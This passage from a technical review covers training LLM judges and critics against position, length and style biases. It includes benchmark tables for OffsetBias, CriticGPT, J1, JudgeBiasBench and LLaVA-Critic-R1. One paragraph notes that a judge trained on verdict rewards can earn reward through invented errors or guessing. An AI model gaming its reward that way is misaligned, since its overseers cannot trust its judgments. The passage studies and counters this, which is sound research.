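| 7B, 3,500 examples | 75.9% | 73.5% | 19.8% | 6.7% |
| 7B, 3,500 examples with swapped copies | 76.5% | 78.9% | 15.3% | 5.8% |
| 7B, 3,500 examples, explanation before scores | 75.5% | 74.4% | 15.1% | 10.6% |
| 7B, 10,000 examples | 78.9% | 78.3% | 17.3% | 4.5% |
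| 7B, 100,000 examples | 83.7% | 82.6% | 12.3% | 5.1% |
| 33B, 3,500 examples | 85.4% | 85.2% | 9.3% | 5.5% |

Training on swapped copies reduced position bias, cutting the gap between the last two columns from 13.1 points to 9.6, but hardly changed agreement with GPT-4. Nearly tripling the ordinary data raised agreement by three points but left the gap at 12.9.

Having the judge write an explanation before scoring reduced its position bias further, narrowing the gap to 4.5 points, but the judge was hardly more consistent and still changed its verdict on about a quarter of the pairs. Base model size also mattered. The 33B judge trained on 3,500 examples had a smaller gap (3.8 points) than the 7B judge trained on 100,000 (7.2 points).

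Training on copies of the examples with the answers swapped can help make a judge more consistent than its teacher. Zhu and colleagues combined this with other techniques to train a 33B judge, which gave the same verdict in both orders on 91.4% of pairs, compared with 85.8% for its teacher, GPT-4.

One of those techniques trains the judge on a mixture of examples with and without reference answers. A judge trained without references favoured the first answer on 29.4% of pairs when it was given them, instead of 19.8%. Training on the mixture reduced the 29.4% to 11.5%.

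Swapped copies may matter less in a large dataset, where the preferred response probably appears in each position about half the time. Park and colleagues trained a judge on more than 270,000 pairs, both with and without swapped copies. Adding the copies raised the judge's consistency by 3.4 points on LLMBar, lowered it by 3.2 on HHH Alignment and left it unchanged on MT-Bench.

### Making the attractive answer the wrong one

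Swapping the order of the answers can't remove a preference for long or polished ones, because length and polish move with the answer. Park and colleagues instead built 8,504 pairs in which the worse answer looks better. For about a third of them, GPT-4 invented an instruction similar to the real one and wrote a polished answer to it, which the researchers paired with a plainer answer to the real instruction. For the rest, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate flaw, such as a false fact or an omission. The researchers dropped the pairs that both GPT-3.5 and a judge trained on ordinary data got right.

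They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct twice, once on 268,000 ordinary preference examples and once on the same data plus the new pairs. The first six rows of the table come from 80 hand-checked test items, each shown in both orders.

| Test | Untrained | Ordinary data | With OffsetBias pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worse answer is longer | 23.5% | 76.5% | 85.3% |
| Worse answer has more specific details | 53.6% | 92.9% | 100% |
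| Worse answer responds to text the user never supplied | 61.5% | 34.6% | 92.3% |
| Worse answer continues the user's text | 79.2% | 83.3% | 95.8% |
| Worse answer obeys a question inside the text | 41.7% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| Worse answer repeats a familiar fact | 58.3% | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| LLMBar, average of adversarial sets | 44.8% | 63.7% | 76.3% |
| MT-Bench, human preferences | 72.2% | 73.7% | 77.9% |

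The ordinary preference data had already removed most of the failures on length, so such data don't always teach a judge to favour long answers. The same data made the judge worse on two other biases, although each of these was measured on only 12 or 13 items.

The new pairs make up 3% of the training data, far too few to change how often the longer answer wins overall. They probably have a large effect because they are hard. A training pair pushes the verdict in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the judge already assigns to the right verdict, so a pair with p = 0.1 pushes 18 times as hard as one with p = 0.95.

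Part of the LLMBar gain comes from the similarity between training and test. In GPTInst, one of LLMBar's sets, the worse response answers a different instruction, as in the off-topic training pairs. Accuracy rose from 73.4% to 91.8% on GPTInst but only from 59.6% to 60.6% on GPTOut. When Park and colleagues left the off-topic pairs out of training, accuracy on the whole of LLMBar fell from 81.4% to 67.2%, while accuracy on MT-Bench barely changed.

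They also warn that a collection of counter-examples "naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction". GPT-4 wrote most of the bad answers, so a judge could learn to reject GPT-4's style instead of looking for errors. The gain on MT-Bench suggests that this did no serious harm there, but when they added the pairs to a reward model's training data, its accuracy on the familiar-fact items fell from 91.7% to 58.3%.

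### From rewarding critiques to rewarding verdicts

OpenAI used deliberate errors in a different way for CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews code for human readers. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe its training:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and checked that a model critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.
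2. They ranked several critiques of the altered code, including their own description of the bug.
3. A reward model learned to predict these rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning made critiques with a high predicted ranking more likely.

CriticGPT and the ChatGPT models it was compared with started from the same checkpoint. McAleese and colleagues estimate that a prompted ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs. This is a large gain for critic training, but the estimate is a rough extrapolation based on the kind of bug CriticGPT had trained on. On bugs that people had found in ordinary ChatGPT answers, CriticGPT made fewer false claims than the production version of ChatGPT, which had received more training, but could also miss more bugs. It did better on both measures than a ChatGPT model with a similar amount of training.

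A critic that lists more problems catches more real bugs and also invents more. To control this, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ × number of highlighted passages

A larger length modifier λ selects longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but contain more false claims. "LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" does not establish which balance would be best for training other models. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

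Later critics dispense with the human rankings and earn a reward only for the verdict, not for the reasoning they write before it. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the judge writes several judgments of the same pair. If judgment i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes judgments with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If six of eight judgments are right, each right one gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the pair has no effect on the judge's training.

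This method takes few resources, but a judge can earn the reward with bad reasoning. A judge that picks the better answer because it invented an error in the worse one still receives the full reward, and a guess is right half the time. The reward does not account for the trade-off that McAleese and colleagues measured.

### Rewarding a verdict only if it holds in both orders

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the reward to counter position bias. The judge sees each pair in both orders within one training batch and earns a reward of 1 only if it is right both times. The table compares the average reward for three ways of handling a pair the judge can't decide.

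| The judge | Reward for each right verdict | Reward only if right both times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always picks the first answer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flips a coin each time | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Makes a guess and keeps to it after the swap | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ordinary reward does not penalize a judge for always picking the first answer, while the stricter reward makes this the worst policy. But the best policy under the stricter reward is a consistent guess, so the judge may switch from position to another cue, such as length, unless the training data also make that cue useless.

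Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 22,000 synthetic pairs. As in OffsetBias, many of the worse answers were generated from an altered instruction. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect small differences in content despite differences in style, and FollowBenchEval tests whether it can check detailed constraints. PPE combines human preferences with checked answers.

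| Benchmark | 8B, before → after | 70B, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | 69.5% → 85.7% | 85.4% → 93.3% |
| RM-Bench | 54.0% → 73.4% | 69.5% → 82.7% |
| PPE, human preferences | 56.4% → 60.3% | 65.9% → 66.3% |
| PPE, checked answers | 54.7% → 59.2% | 65.7% → 72.9% |
| JudgeBench, both orders | 32.3% → 42.0% | 48.6% → 60.0% |
| FollowBenchEval, both orders | 30.2% → 48.3% | 52.2% → 69.3% |

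The first four rows show the judge each pair of answers in a single order, so greater consistency alone would not raise those scores. The trained 8B judge scores higher than the untrained 70B model on RM-Bench but lower on JudgeBench and PPE's checked answers. So training made up for a smaller base model where style can mislead the judge, but not where the judge has to work out which answer is correct.

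The training method matters too. EvalPlanner, a judge trained on the same pairs with direct preference optimisation, scored 30.2% on JudgeBench at 8B, slightly below the untrained model. But reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee an improvement, as JudgeLRM-3B's decline on SAGE's hard set showed.

### JudgeBiasBench: twelve biases before and after training

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* introduces JudgeBiasBench, which tests a wider range of biases, and a training method aimed at all of them. The researchers started with pairs of answers that people had already compared, and altered each pair to favour the worse answer.

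| Group | Biases | Alteration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superficial quality | Length, citing authorities, attractive formatting, confident tone, flattery, emotional tone, specific details | Gemini 2.0 Flash adds the feature to the worse answer and weakens or removes it in the better one |
| Context | Majority opinion, apparent reflection | The prompt claims that most people prefer the worse answer, or a "wait, wait, wait" before it makes it look like a correction |
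| Presentation | Position | The worse answer moves to first place |
| Diversity | Gender, race | The better answer opens by stating its author's gender or race |

Gemini 2.5 Pro checked that the better answer was still better in the pairs with rewritten answers or identity statements. The final benchmark has 4,504 pairs.

The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate, the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong after the alteration. If a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right and 20 of those verdicts become wrong, its rate is 25%. Random changes count too, so a judge that picks at random every time has a rate of 50%.

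Prometheus 2 7B had the highest overall bias rate, 42.4%, and reached 68.4% for confident tone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate, 10.2%. These comparisons don't show the effect of critic training, but Selene Mini, a critic-tuned judge made from Llama-3.1-8B, had a bias rate of 23.9%, against 31.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no critic training. However, Selene Mini picked the correct answer less often on JudgeBench (24.9% against 30.3%).

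For the training data, GPT-4o wrote flawed answers that displayed a target feature, such as a confident tone. For context and position biases, the researchers altered the prompt or the order of the answers, as in the benchmark. They trained two kinds of judge on these data.

The generative judges, which write out their reasoning, first learned from a small set of GPT-4o's reasoning examples. GRPO then gave them 1 for a right verdict and subtracted 0.5 for a wrong format. The scoring judges, which are reward models, learned by contrasting one good answer with several bad ones. If s⁺ is the score of the good answer, s⁻ that of the ordinary bad answer and s̃ᵢ those of the attractive bad answers, the loss is

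L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s̃ᵢ/τ)) ]

where τ controls how strongly differences in score count. With τ = 1 and one attractive bad answer, a judge that gives the good answer 2 and both bad ones 0 has a loss of 0.24. If it also gives the attractive bad answer 2, the loss rises to 0.76.

In the table, "ordinary" training uses no altered pairs. The last column averages scores on JudgeBench and three other general benchmarks for judges, where generative judges get credit only if they are right in both orders of the two responses.

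| Judge | Original pairs | Altered pairs | Sensitivity rate | JudgeBench | Four benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B generative, untrained | 71.7% | 61.4% | 26.9% | 37.1% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B generative, ordinary | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% | 53.4% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B generative, targeted | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 49.7% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B scoring, ordinary | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% | 60.9% | 72.9% |
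| Qwen2.5-7B scoring, targeted | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% | 58.3% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B scoring, ordinary | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% | 60.6% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B scoring, targeted | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% | 56.6% | 72.4% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the generative judge's sensitivity rate by 6.2 points, and targeted training lowered it by another 9.9. The targeted judges scored 2.6 to 4.0 points lower on JudgeBench than those with ordinary training, but their other losses in performance were small.

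The accuracy columns show that after targeted training, all three judges did 5.0 to 6.5 points better on altered pairs than on original ones. An unbiased judge should do about equally well on both, and the sensitivity rate does not capture this difference. In the training data, the added feature always favoured the worse answer, so the judges may have learned to reject answers because of the feature. Park and colleagues warned about this opposite bias.

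The sensitivity rate counts only verdicts that go from right to wrong, but changes from wrong to right can be estimated from the accuracy figures. Counting both, the alterations changed about 22% of the generative judge's verdicts after ordinary training and about 21% after targeted training. By this estimate, the judge was about equally sensitive to the features after either kind of training, and targeted training mainly changed the direction of its errors. The scoring judges did become less sensitive, with changes on 21% to 23% of pairs instead of 30% or 31%. This could be tested directly by adding each feature to the better answer and checking whether the targeted judges start to reject it.

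More altered data didn't help much. The generative judge had its lowest sensitivity rate when trained on one altered pair for every four ordinary ones. With equal numbers of each, the rate was slightly higher (11.9%), and accuracy on RewardBench had fallen from 79.7% to 75.2%.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B parameters. Accuracy rose with size for both kinds of judge. The sensitivity rate fell with size for generative judges but stayed low at every size for scoring judges. At least for scoring judges, then, accuracy depended on the base model much more than this measure of bias did.

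All twelve biases were in the training data, so these results can't show whether the gains extend to a new bias. The closest evidence comes from judges trained on OffsetBias pairs, which weren't designed around these twelve. Compared with ordinary training, the sensitivity rate was almost the same for the generative judge, at 20.5%, and 3.5 to 3.7 points lower for the scoring judges. This suggests weak transfer, although the generative judge here learned by supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Leaving one bias out of the training at a time would give a clearer answer.

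### LLaVA-Critic-R1: a critic that also answers better

In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied verdict rewards to judging answers about images. They took about 40,000 pairs from LLaVA-Critic's dataset, discarded GPT's critiques and criteria, and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO. The verdict counted for 90% of the reward and the format for 10%.

They also trained the same base model to copy the critiques for those pairs, and another version with a reward for format alone. The last column is the average score on 22 benchmarks where the model answers questions itself.

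| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF | Own answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 50.7% | 71.8% | 53.4 |
| Untrained, prompted to reason first | 52.1% | 71.8% | 53.7 |
| Trained to copy critiques | 51.9% | 72.1% | 52.8 |
| Rewarded for format only | 55.6% | 69.6% | 54.0 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 61.5% | 74.7% | 56.4 |

Copying the critiques did almost nothing for this base model as a judge, although the same kind of data had greatly improved the older LLaVA-OneVision-7B on other tests. Rewarding the verdict worked better and also improved the model's own answers by 3.0 points. (Wang and colleagues give the gain as 5.7%, but that is a relative figure and includes the judging benchmarks.)

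In another test, LLaVA-Critic-R1 generated 128 answers to each question on five benchmarks, and a judge chose one through a series of pairwise comparisons. On average, the chosen answers were right 59.4% of the time when the judge was the Qwen model without critic training, and 64.0% when it was LLaVA-Critic-R1. A majority vote reached 58.3%. Both judges chose from answers by the same model, so the difference between them comes from judging.

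However, models that answer questions better do not always judge better. An overlapping team trained ThinkLite-VL-7B from the same Qwen model to solve visual problems. It answers questions better than Qwen but averages 57.2% on the two judging benchmarks, compared with Qwen's 61.3%. After critic training it reached 64.9%, still below LLaVA-Critic-R1's 68.1%. The model that was better at answering questions became the worse critic, which counts against the strict claim that the base model's capability sets the limit.

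### Does critic training add ability or bring it out?

LLaVA-Critic-R1 may give better answers because training it as a judge added new abilities, or because the training helped it use abilities it already had. Wang and colleagues credit a stricter habit of reasoning before answering and better visual perception. The format-only version achieved about 0.6 points of the 3.0-point improvement, so the habit alone explains only about a fifth of it.

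Some evidence suggests that the model already had much of the ability. The training pairs came mostly from image descriptions and questions about ordinary photographs, yet its score on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images, rose from 22.1 to 30.6. It is unlikely to have learned new mathematics from photographs. The rewards also carry little information. Each verdict has three possible values, so 40,000 verdicts contain at most 40,000 × log₂ 3 bits, or about 8 kilobytes, though the model could also pick up some facts from the answers it reads and discusses.

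Training with shuffled labels would be a useful control. The model would still practise comparing answers and writing out its reasoning, but the rewards would no longer depend on which answer was better. Any remaining gain could not come from learning to judge correctly.

Researchers could test whether critic training adds ability or only brings out what the base model already has by asking the untrained model directly about the fact that decides each test pair. If two descriptions disagree about the number of cars on a train, for example, researchers would ask the model many times how many cars there are. If training only brings out existing ability, it should help mainly on pairs where the untrained model usually answers correctly. The base model would then still limit the judge, but the limit would be higher than its untrained judging score suggests. If the judge also improved on new pairs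 where the untrained model didn't know the deciding fact, training would have added ability.

Researchers could test the model's own answers in the same way, by sampling the untrained and trained models hundreds of times on open-ended problems and looking for problems that only the trained model ever solves. Multiple-choice questions would not work, because guessing alone would find nearly every correct answer in that many attempts.
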